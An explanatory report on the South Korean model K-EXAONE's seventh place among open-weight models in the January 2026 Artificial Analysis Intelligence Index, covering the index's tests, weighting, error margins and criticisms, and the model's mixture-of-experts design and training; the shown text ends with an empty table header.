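# K-EXAONE's Seventh Place in the January 2026 Artificial Analysis Ranking of Open-Weight AI Models

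## What was announced in January 2026?

K-EXAONE is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, made by LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of South Korea's LG Group. On 11 January 2026 the laboratory announced that K-EXAONE had scored 32 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from a set of tests. The score ranked K-EXAONE seventh among open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run, and first among Korean models. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reports that six of the top ten open-weight models came from China and three from the United States, so K-EXAONE was the only one from another country.

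LG Group, whose businesses range from electronics and chemicals to telecommunications and energy, launched LG AI Research in December 2020 as its AI research hub. The laboratory presented the first EXAONE model the following year. The name stands for "Expert AI for Everyone", according to LG AI Research's *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026), the English press release of 12 January. K-EXAONE itself had come out on 31 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE*, the testing company's page on the model. The model handles only text. It has 236 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and uses about 23 billion of them at a time.

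LG AI Research built K-EXAONE for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest funded by the South Korean government to develop domestic models. Teams are eliminated in stages. Five consortia were competing in January 2026, and the first round of judging was due to end that month.

LG AI Research also reported that K-EXAONE averaged 72 points across thirteen benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in the first round of the contest, placing first among the five teams on ten of them. This 72 can't be compared with the 32 from Artificial Analysis, because the two scores come from different collections of tests. The company added that K-EXAONE had climbed to second place in the trend ranking of Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, and that Epoch AI, an American non-profit that tracks the field, had put it on a list of notable models. A trend ranking mostly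 reflects attention. The Artificial Analysis result is more informative for comparing K-EXAONE with foreign models, because an outside company gave them all the same tests.

### The ten places

The newspapers that reported the announcement gave the number of models from each country for the other nine but did not name them. Most of them can still be identified.

| Rank | Company | Country | Model | Score |
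|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-4.7 | 42 |
| 2 | DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 |
| 3 to 5, order uncertain | Moonshot | China | probably Kimi K2 Thinking | between 33 and 42 |
| 3 to 5, order uncertain | MiniMax | China | probably a model of the M2 series | between 33 and 42 |
| 3 to 5, order uncertain | Xiaomi | China | probably MiMo-V2-Flash | between 33 and 42 |
| 6 | OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
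| 7 | LG AI Research | South Korea | K-EXAONE | 32 |
| 8 to 10 | unnamed | one from China, two from the United States | unnamed | 32 or lower |

The entries for Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi are partly inferred. Their models ranked between GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, so their scores must lie between those two. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 27 January and MiniMax's M2.5 to 12 February, too late for a list that LG AI Research was already citing on 11 January. Moonshot's entry was therefore probably Kimi K2 Thinking, and MiniMax's was probably an earlier M2 model. Xiaomi's was most likely MiMo-V2-Flash, which Modular, a company that makes software for running models, lists in its catalogue at 309 billion parameters.

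The top ten included six Chinese models and three American ones. Models from five Chinese companies and OpenAI ranked above K-EXAONE, so places eight to ten must have gone to one Chinese model and two American ones.

Zhipu also trades as Z.ai, so sources name it differently. Modular lists GLM-4.7 under "Zhipu AI", while *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article on the next model in the series, uses only "Z.ai". Epoch AI's data gives both names, as "Z.ai (Zhipu AI)".

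LG AI Research's K-EXAONE scored one point below OpenAI's downloadable model, which ranked directly above it, and ten points below the leader, Zhipu's model. Its seventh-place rank alone does not show how close it was to OpenAI's model or how far it was from Zhipu's.

### What "open-weight" means

A trained language model is a very large file of parameters, also called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish this file, while developers of closed models keep it on their own or their partners' machines and sell access over the internet. When LG AI Research made its announcement, the leading closed models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. OpenAI had also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

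*오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*, a Korean-language Artificial Analysis page that compares open-weight models, defines them as models whose weights people can download. Users can then host these models on their own infrastructure and fine-tune them, which means training them further on material they choose. Artificial Analysis says many people call them open source.

That habit blurs a real difference. Full open source would also require the code that produced the model and the training data, or at least a thorough account of it, under a licence that lets people freely use and change all of it. Someone with only the weights can run and adapt K-EXAONE, but can't rebuild it from scratch or inspect the texts it was trained on. LG AI Research published a technical report on the architecture, training method and evaluations, which helps other researchers a good deal but doesn't supply the data or code. A model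 is either open-weight or not, but openness in the wider sense is a matter of degree, and Artificial Analysis scores it separately on an Openness Index from 0 to 100.

Models in the same open-weight ranking can come with quite different rights for users. Daum's *LG’s AI model EXAONE 4.0 ranks 11th globally*, a July 2025 report on an earlier LG model, describes open-weight models as ones whose weights are available "for modification and redistribution". This is stricter than Artificial Analysis's standard, because a developer can let people download a model and still limit what they do with it. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE under its own licence, which permits commercial use. In July 2026 it switched to Apache 2.0 for the successor, K-EXAONE 2.0. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that allows commercial use without such limits.

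A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Kimi K2 Thinking has more than a trillion parameters and takes up over 600 gigabytes. Understanding AI mentions a hobbyist who got a compressed version working on a personal computer, at half a token per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most people who use such a model pay someone else to host it, much as they would pay for a closed one. K-EXAONE is several times smaller, and LG AI Research promoted it as able to run on A100-class processors, an older generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Even so, the company offered free access through a hosting service until 28 January, presumably because few of the people who wanted to try the model had such chips.

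Open weights probably most benefit organisations that have their own hardware and a reason to keep control, such as a hospital that can't send records to an outside company or a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Closed models may not be an option for them, which makes a ranking of only open-weight models the relevant one.

### The index and the company behind it

A composite index combines many results into one number, much as a school averages a pupil's marks across subjects. 서 (2026), in the Korean newspaper article *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, describes the Intelligence Index as combining separate benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Version 4.0, used for the January ranking, averaged ten benchmarks. A single number makes it easier to compare dozens of models, but two models with the same score can be good at different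 things, and changing the choice of tests can reorder the list even if the models stay the same.

K-EXAONE's score is also easy to misread as a failing percentage mark. The highest score of any model was only 51, and Artificial Analysis had deliberately made the index harder that month. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that version 4.0 replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 had scored almost 97 per cent on one of the discarded tests, a set of competition mathematics problems. On one of the new tests, a set of unpublished doctoral-level physics problems, it scored 11.6 per cent, the highest result of any model.

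Scores from different versions of the index aren't on the same scale, so they can't be compared directly. LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored about 64 in July 2025, twice what K-EXAONE scored six months later, but that was on an older version with different tests.

Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests AI systems and publishes results on their ability, speed and price. It runs the benchmarks itself rather than only collecting developers' own figures, and gives each model identical prompts and the same limited set of tools. George Cameron, its co-founder and chief product officer, told 장 (2026) in the interview *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* that the company focuses solely on finding the best way to measure AI. Its investors include Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, as the article on version 4.0 discloses. None of this is a reason to distrust the January scores in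 particular, but the most quoted league table in the field is one firm's product, and that firm decides what goes into it.

### "Seventh globally"

Some coverage did not say at first that the ranking was limited to open-weight models. Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* omits this restriction from its headline and its opening paragraph, which places K-EXAONE seventh among the world's top ten AI models. The article mentions the restriction only later. Digital Today and The Korea Times included it alongside the ranking.

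LG AI Research, like the newspaper, used the looser wording in its English press release. It wrote that K-EXAONE "ranked 7th globally and 1st in South Korea" on the Intelligence Index, and mentioned open-weight models only in the next paragraph, where it described the top ten. A hurried reader could easily mistake the first statement for a ranking of all models.

K-EXAONE ranked seventh among open-weight models only. The list left out closed models, which held the top of the full index. The scores for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

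| Model | Company | Access | Score | Lead over K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | closed | 51 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | 49 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | closed | 48 | 16 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | open-weight | 42 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | open-weight | 33 | 1 |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | open-weight | 32 | 0 |

Those three closed models and six open-weight models were ahead of K-EXAONE, so it was tenth at best among all models. It probably ranked lower, since the three are only the top closed models.

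The gaps between scores are more informative than the rank. GLM-4.7, the top open-weight model, trailed GPT-5.2, the top closed model, by nine points, and K-EXAONE trailed GLM-4.7 by ten. OpenAI's own open-weight model, which narrowly beat K-EXAONE to sixth place, scored 18 points below GPT-5.2.

When LG AI Research publicised the results of EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, it led with the model's rank of eleventh among all models, level with Anthropic's closed Claude 4 Opus. Among open-weight models alone, EXAONE 4.0 ranked fourth, behind models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. In January 2026, the company gave K-EXAONE's rank among open-weight models but not its overall rank.

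## How does Artificial Analysis arrive at a score?

K-EXAONE's score of 32 points is a weighted average of its results on ten tests. Artificial Analysis introduced this set of tests, version 4.0 of its index, less than a week before LG AI Research announced the ranking, and used it until June 2026. The tests fall into four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that each category makes up a quarter of the score.

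### The ten tests

Vyas's *LLM Benchmark Results* lists the tests in each category, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the company runs and scores them.

The agents category has two tests, both of which require a model to finish a job over many steps. GDPval-AA assigns office work from 44 occupations, and the model must produce finished files such as spreadsheets or slides. It can use a command line and the web. Because there is no answer key, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares unlabeled files from two models and picks a winner or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model works as a phone company's support agent in 114 simulated cases. Another language model plays the customer, who can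 also change settings on the phone. The tested model passes if the problem, such as a loss of mobile data, is fixed at the end.

Coding also has two tests. Terminal-Bench Hard consists of 44 tasks at a computer's command line, such as recovering a password and modernising a program written in COBOL, an old business language. Each task has several automatic checks, and the model has to pass all of them. In SciCode, the model writes Python programs for scientific calculations. The problems are split into steps, with background notes by scientists, and the model gets credit for each step it solves.

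The general category has the most varied tests. For each of the 100 questions in AA-LCR (long context reasoning), the model has to read about 100,000 tokens of company reports, legal texts and similar documents. A language model then checks the answer against the official one. IFBench has 294 prompts with precise instructions on matters such as counting and formatting, and a program checks whether the model followed them.

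AA-Omniscience, the third general test, consists of 6,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The index uses both accuracy and the hallucination rate subtracted from 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate, so it contributed 54 and 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had lower accuracy, at 43 per cent, but also a lower hallucination rate, at 58 per cent, so it contributed 43 and 42. Claude therefore gained more index points from this test.

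Three tests measure scientific reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing would earn about 25 per cent. A program reads off the letter the model chose. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,158 expert-level questions from many disciplines, and a language model compares each answer with the official one. CritPt has 70 unpublished, research-level physics problems. The model must answer with a number, a formula or a short program, which goes to a grading server belonging to the researchers who wrote the test.

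### From ten results to one number

The formula for version 4.0 is:

**Index = 0.25 × Agents + 0.25 × Coding + 0.25 × General + 0.25 × Scientific reasoning**

Each category score is a weighted average of the tests in that category. A single test adds to the total the model's score multiplied by the test's weight in the whole index. An Elo rating must first be converted to a percentage. For a similar test in its current index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50 per cent.

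The weights inside the categories are only partly known. VentureBeat reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 6.25 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination another 6.25 per cent, which together is half of the general category. AA-LCR and IFBench shared the other half, presumably equally. For the remaining categories, Artificial Analysis's version history gives only the total weight of 25 per cent each.

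We can get a reasonable range by assuming either that the tests in a category counted equally or that they had the same relative weights as in version 4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the full list of weights for that version in June. Terminal-Bench counted twice as much as SciCode, and Humanity's Last Exam twice as much as GPQA or CritPt. The table applies each assumption to the scores that Artificial Analysis lists for K-EXAONE. Weights are shares of the whole index, so a test with 12.5 per cent makes up half of its category.

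| Test | Category | K-EXAONE's score | Weight if equal | Points | Weight in June proportions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Agents | 74.3 | 12.5% | 9.3 | 10.3% | 7.6 |
| GDPval-AA | Agents | not comparable | 12.5% | ? | 14.7% | ? |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Coding | 22.7 | 12.5% | 2.8 | 16.7% | 3.8 |
| SciCode | Coding | missing | 12.5% | ? | 8.3% | ? |
| IFBench | General | 64.7 | 6.25% | 4.0 | 6.25% | 4.0 |
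| AA-LCR | General | not comparable | 6.25% | ? | 6.25% | ? |
| AA-Omniscience | General | missing | 12.5% | ? | 12.5% | ? |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 78.3 | 8.3% | 6.5 | 6.25% | 4.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Scientific reasoning | 13.9 | 8.3% | 1.2 | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| CritPt | Scientific reasoning | 1.1 | 8.3% | 0.1 | 6.25% | 0.1 |
| **The six known scores together** | | | 56% | **about 24** | 58% | **about 22** |

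So six of the ten tests supply roughly 22 to 24 of the 32 points. The coding tests seem to have been weighted two to one, so GDPval-AA may also have counted twice as much as τ²-Bench. In that case, the six tests would supply about 21 points.

The other four tests must supply the remaining 8 to 11 points. K-EXAONE's listed scores don't include SciCode or AA-Omniscience, and its listed scores on the other two tests can't be used to calculate the January total. The 61.3 per cent on AA-LCR comes from a later edition of the test, for which Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys and changed the grader. The GDPval-AA rating of 377 is on a later Elo scale, anchored to a DeepSeek model that didn't exist in January. If the original AA-LCR result was close to 61.3 per cent, it added almost four points, leaving four to seven for GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-Omniscience together.

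Someone with all ten results might not be able to reproduce the official score exactly. The published results are rounded, and Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating it uses in the index, so the displayed rating can differ from the one in the total. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* uses the component scores to compare models' strengths but takes the total directly from Artificial Analysis.

### Testing conditions

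Artificial Analysis started running tests itself because the results that developers published weren't comparable. Micah Hill-Smith, its co-founder and chief executive, gave an example in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). When Google wanted its Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, it wrote 32 worked examples for each topic and put them before the questions. A few points gained this way can change which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis uses standard prompts with no worked examples, a method called zero-shot prompting.

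Some settings still vary with the model. Reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow before they answer. Their temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, is 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. If a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times.

A model's output is partly random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis therefore runs many of the tests several times (three for Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench, five for IFBench and CritPt) and counts every attempt equally. K-EXAONE's 22.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard corresponds to 30 successes in 132 attempts, and its 1.1 per cent on CritPt to four in 350.

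Repeating the tests is expensive. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a ...* puts the cost of running GPT-5.2 through the index at $2,322. According to George Cameron, Artificial Analysis's published costs assume a single pass through the tests, so the company actually spends more.

Language models mark four of the ten tests. Gemini 3 Pro judged GDPval-AA when version 4.0 came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked Humanity's Last Exam, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B marked AA-LCR, and one of Google's Gemini Flash models marked AA-Omniscience. Those four tests make up between 40 and 48 per cent of the index, depending on the weights. The grader mostly checks whether an answer means the same as the official one, but in GDPval-AA it picks the better of two pieces of work.

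The index consists of text tasks in English, so K-EXAONE's score of 32 does not reflect its ability in Korean, which matters a good deal in a contest to build Korea's national models. Artificial Analysis has a separate Multilingual Index that covers 16 languages, including Korean.

### How much one point means

Artificial Analysis estimates that the margin of error on an index score is less than plus or minus one point, with 95 per cent confidence. It based this estimate on experiments in which it ran certain models through the tests more than ten times.

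The margin of error on the gap between two models' scores is wider than the margin on either score, because both scores can be off. If each score has a margin of ±1, the gap has a margin of √(1² + 1²), or about ±1.4. The one-point gap between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in sixth place and K-EXAONE in seventh falls inside that margin. On the same assumptions, the odds are still roughly nine to one that gpt-oss-120b is the better model on these tests, but that falls short of the usual standard of proof. Rounding adds to the doubt, because scores shown as 33 and 32 could be 32.6 and 32.4, or 33.4 and 31.6.

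Artificial Analysis says the margin of error on each score is less than one point. If it were ±0.7 or smaller, a gap of one full point between two scores would be statistically significant.

The gap between fifth and sixth place was larger. It was at least two points, since the published scores are whole numbers, and that is outside the ±1.4. It therefore makes more sense to treat gpt-oss-120b and K-EXAONE as a pair, some way below the five Chinese models, than to give much weight to which of them was sixth. The same applies to first place, where GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 42.

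All of this accounts only for variation between runs, not for the choice of test questions, and some of the tests are small. If K-EXAONE had solved one more of the 44 Terminal-Bench tasks on all three attempts, its score on that test would have risen by 2.3 points and its index score by 0.3 or 0.4. About three such tasks would have closed the gap with gpt-oss-120b. A different but equally sensible selection of 44 tasks could well have reversed their order.

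Scores also changed slightly without a new version. The Decoder listed GPT-5.2 at 50 when version 4.0 came out, while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* listed it at 51. The company revised the GDPval-AA ratings while version 4.0 was in use, after improving how it handled rare software failures, but it isn't clear that this caused the difference. The one-point difference is as large as the gap between sixth and seventh place.

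### Why the tests change

Version 4.0 dropped three tests: MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks. They had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high to be told apart. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

Judging models by competition mathematics alone can make them look nearly equal when their index scores are far apart. K-EXAONE scored 90.3 per cent on AIME 2025, less than seven points behind GPT-5.2, but the two models are 19 points apart on version 4.0 of the index.

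Replacing easy tests with hard ones lowered every model's score. The leading model scored 73 on the previous version of the index and about 50 on the new one. Artificial Analysis wanted to leave room for future models to score higher.

Tests become less useful as models improve, and also because questions and answers from a public test can end up in the text a model is trained on. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the first version of the index, from January 2024, would now be completely saturated. One of its tests involved writing simple Python functions, which even small models can now do.

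New versions have sometimes followed each other quickly, and version 2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025. Frequent changes make it harder to follow a model over time, but the company also has to keep the index informative. When it announced version 4.2 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates during a run of major model launches to keep the index stable. By then it had removed two more of the ten January tests, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, because they were saturated.

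### Criticisms of the index

Artificial Analysis sets the weights by judgement. It had given coding as much weight as scientific reasoning, but it changed the weights in June 2026, when version 4.1 gave 34 per cent to agents and only 18 per cent to the general tests. Neither set of weights matters much to someone who wants a model to summarise long documents.

Hill-Smith says the index is the best *single* number for how capable a model is, and that the company publishes all the separate results because one number can't capture everything. That concedes most of the objection, but *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) offers a stronger defence. It compared several ways of predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its known results on others, using data on 605 model configurations and 14 benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index and a plain average of category scores did almost equally well,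 at 0.883 and 0.864 on one measure, with standard errors of about 0.02. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the index kept its original components, which can include the benchmark being predicted. Still, it suggests that the exact weights don't matter much for separating strong models from weak ones, though they can matter when two models are a point apart.

Other complaints are about what the index leaves out. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, an article in the Korean newspaper Edaily, lists Korean language ability, work in specific industries, cost, speed and stability in everyday service. Kim also quotes a member of a subcommittee of Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, who thought the index useful for quick comparisons but doubted that it could fully measure how well AI agents do real work, because that requires examining the whole process and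 not just the result. Two Korean developers, Upstage and SK Telecom, raised similar doubts with the newspaper about relying on one metric, though both had just scored below a rival on a later version of the index. Artificial Analysis reports speed and price separately from the index, and it increased the share of agent work from a quarter in version 4.0 to a third in version 4.1.

The objection Hill-Smith takes most seriously is that developers aim for whatever gets measured. Even without cheating by training on the answers, a laboratory that knows which tests count can put its effort into those skills, and its scores then rise faster than its models' general usefulness. He thinks this happened with competition mathematics, and that there is "no silver bullet" except to keep building new tests.

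Keeping test material private also makes the score harder to game. Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions, and the solutions to CritPt are private. Those two tests made up about a fifth of version 4.0, so developers could study the material behind around four fifths of the score. In September 2026 the company raised the private share to 40 per cent, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE a few days before version 4.0 appeared, so it can't have tailored the model to that version's exact mix of tests. But it and all its competitors could have prepared for the seven tests carried over from version 3.0.

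A developer could also cheat by giving Artificial Analysis a better model than it gives its own customers. To catch this, the company opens accounts that can't be traced to it and runs the tests again, under what it calls its mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith says no laboratory has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either. The trick would be even riskier with an open-weight model, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the tests.

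A language model used as a grader might favour its own work. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro for this bias and found none, according to Latent Space. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top two places on GDPval-AA under a Google judge, which is consistent with that finding but doesn't prove it. The company still replaced the single judge with a panel of three models in June 2026, and it says it uses panels in a similar test partly to reduce such bias.

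Simple marking errors have probably mattered more. Besides the faulty answer keys in AA-LCR, the company found that its 60-second time limit on SciCode had failed programs that were correct but slow. After replacing several graders, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that scores had risen slightly and the ranking was largely the same. This is reassuring about the broad order of the models, but a slight change is enough to matter between scores of 33 and 32.

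### How the company earns its money

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project, and its founders paid for the tests themselves, which at first cost only hundreds of dollars. By the time of the Latent Space interview, just before version 4.0 came out, it had a little over 20 employees. It made its money by selling reports and advice to businesses choosing AI products and by running private tests for companies that make them. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions for AI laboratories and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter.

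Some of Artificial Analysis's customers may also be developers it ranks. The founders say that nobody pays to appear on the public website and nobody can pay for a better result. They argue that the business depends on this, because a ranking that was for sale would be worthless to the people who buy its reports.

The investors also have ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis names eight backers, including Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board. Another backer, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, conducted the Latent Space interview. He asked fairly direct questions about money and manipulation, but many of the company's replies to its critics come from that interview with one of its own investors.

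## Why did K-EXAONE score 32?

K-EXAONE trailed the leading Chinese models most on multi-step customer support, command-line work, and expert questions from many fields. It was close to them on competition mathematics and general knowledge. The gaps probably have more to do with how much text LG AI Research trained the model on and the tasks used in later training than with the model's design, which resembles that of its competitors.

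### Experts and attention

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, and each layer works on it in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, the feed-forward network, transforms the result and holds most of the model's parameters. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi et al., 2026) describes a model with 48 such layers.

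In a dense model, such as LG's earlier EXAONE 4.0, every token uses the whole feed-forward network. K-EXAONE instead uses a mixture of experts, with layers that contain 128 smaller networks, called experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router scores the 128 experts for each token and sends the token to the top eight. The layer combines their outputs with that of the shared expert. The router makes a new selection for every token at every layer, from more than a trillion possible sets of eight. The router and the experts are trained together, and nobody assigns experts to subjects such as chemistry or Korean. Developers have to keep the router from favouring a few experts and leaving the rest untrained.

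Nine of 129 experts is 7 per cent, but 23 billion of 236 billion parameters is almost 10 per cent. The difference comes from the parts that every token uses, mainly attention. If E is the number of parameters in the experts and R the number in everything else, then:

**E + R = 236 billion**

**(9/129) × E + R = 23 billion**

Solving the two equations puts about 229 billion parameters in the experts and only 7 billion elsewhere.

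The design needs about a tenth as many operations per token as a dense model of the same size, but it doesn't save memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 236 billion parameters have to stay loaded. At one byte each, they take up 236 gigabytes, which requires at least three 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

Attention also takes a lot of computation, because each token normally attends to all the earlier ones. K-EXAONE uses this global attention in only 12 of its layers. In the other 36, each token attends to a sliding window of just 128 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. The global layers still carry information from further back.

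The saving grows with the length of the text. K-EXAONE can handle up to 262,144 tokens (256K) at once. At the end of a text that long, a model with 48 global layers would make about 12.6 million comparisons with earlier tokens to process one new token. K-EXAONE makes 12 × 262,144 + 36 × 128, or about 3.15 million, which is about a quarter as many. It also needs about a quarter of the memory to store earlier tokens.

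LG says K-EXAONE cuts memory and computation by 70 per cent compared with EXAONE 4.0, The Korea Times reports. In Asia Economy's *Reduced Computation, Outperforming ChatGPT... LG AI Research Unveils 'K-Exaone'*, Choi Junggyu, who heads the laboratory's AI agent group, puts the whole training workload at about 30 per cent of the previous level. That is hard to reconcile with the parameter counts, because K-EXAONE uses 23 billion parameters for each token, only 28 per cent fewer than EXAONE 4.0's 32 billion. Attention adds little computation on the fairly short texts that make up most of the training, so the 70 per cent most likely refers to attention on long texts.

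Two further features make the model faster or cheaper to run. One is multi-token prediction, in which an extra module predicts the token after next. According to LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, this makes the model about 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory switched it off for its own tests, so it did not affect those scores.

The other is a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. LG AI Research enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from about 100,000 to 150,000 entries. About a fifth of the entries are common word combinations, so "New York" can be a single token. Each token now covers about 30 per cent more text on average.

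### Training, step by step

In pre-training, the first phase of training, K-EXAONE learned to predict the next token in 11 trillion tokens of text. LG AI Research trained it first on general knowledge, then on specialised knowledge and finally on reasoning, for which the lab generated examples that spell out the steps towards an answer. The lab did the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take less computing power to process. With the new tokenizer, 11 trillion tokens hold about as much text as 14 trillion did with the old one.

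The laboratory then trained the model to handle longer texts, raising the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 33,000 and then to 260,000. A model trained only on long texts at this stage can get worse at short ones, so LG AI Research mixed in good short examples. It regularly checked progress with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires the model to find one fact hidden in a long text.

The next step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples of instructions and good responses. Connecting a model to real software tools for practice is slow and expensive, so LG AI Research built simulated tools and gave each task a clear criterion for success. The company says this gave K-EXAONE hundreds of tool-use tasks to learn from.

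Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following that a program could check, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the common form of this method, the model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

**advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the group**

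If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training shifts the model towards the right ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

LG's two accounts differ on what happened to the questions that the model got wrong every time. LG AI Research writes on its website that its algorithm, AGAPO, gives the wrong answers to these questions a small negative reward so that the model can learn from failure. In the technical report, Choi and colleagues instead describe dropping questions on which all the answers earn the same reward. The website may be describing an earlier version of the algorithm. The difference matters somewhat because these are the hardest questions.

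The last step was preference learning. K-EXAONE generated several responses to a prompt, and LG AI Research scored them by fixed rules, such as whether the response was safe, and by looser criteria, such as logic and naturalness. Training then made the model more likely to produce responses like those with higher scores.

### How much computation went into it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that go into training a model. A common estimate multiplies the active parameters by the training tokens and then by six. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when training corrects the error. For K-EXAONE:

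**6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOPs**

Choi and colleagues report the same total. It covers only pre-training.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi have also published how many tokens they used to pre-train their models, so the same estimate works for three of the five Chinese companies that ranked above LG. DeepSeek's figure is for V3, which it developed into V3.2.

| Model | Index score | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOPs) |
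|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | between 33 and 42 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | between 33 and 42 | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| K-EXAONE | 32 | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

K-EXAONE was trained with about half the compute of the first two. MiMo-V2-Flash is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it has fewer active parameters than K-EXAONE but was trained on about two and a half times as many tokens, and it scored higher. The estimates are rough because they leave out later training, and one developer's tokens may hold more text than another's.

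OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens it used to train gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that training took 2.1 million H100 hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs often achieve 20 to 40 per cent of that. That implies a total of 1.5 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, so OpenAI probably used at least as much compute as LG to train a model with half of K-EXAONE's total parameters and less than a quarter of its active ones.

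### Where the points went

Two websites copied Artificial Analysis's results while version 4.0 of the index was in use, and their copies fill some gaps in K-EXAONE's record. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* gives K-EXAONE an index score of 32.1, with 35.6 per cent on SciCode and 55.7 on AA-LCR. Design for Online lists gpt-oss-120b at 33.3 in *OpenAI* and GLM-4.7 at 42.1 in *Z.ai*.

The table below converts the differences into index points. It assumes that Terminal-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval-AA each counted twice as much as any other test in their category. This assumption fits at least for coding, where a two-to-one weighting gives exactly the combined score of 27.0 that LLMBase lists for K-EXAONE. A minus sign means K-EXAONE lost points to the other model.

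| Test | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Index points against gpt-oss-120b | Index points against GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
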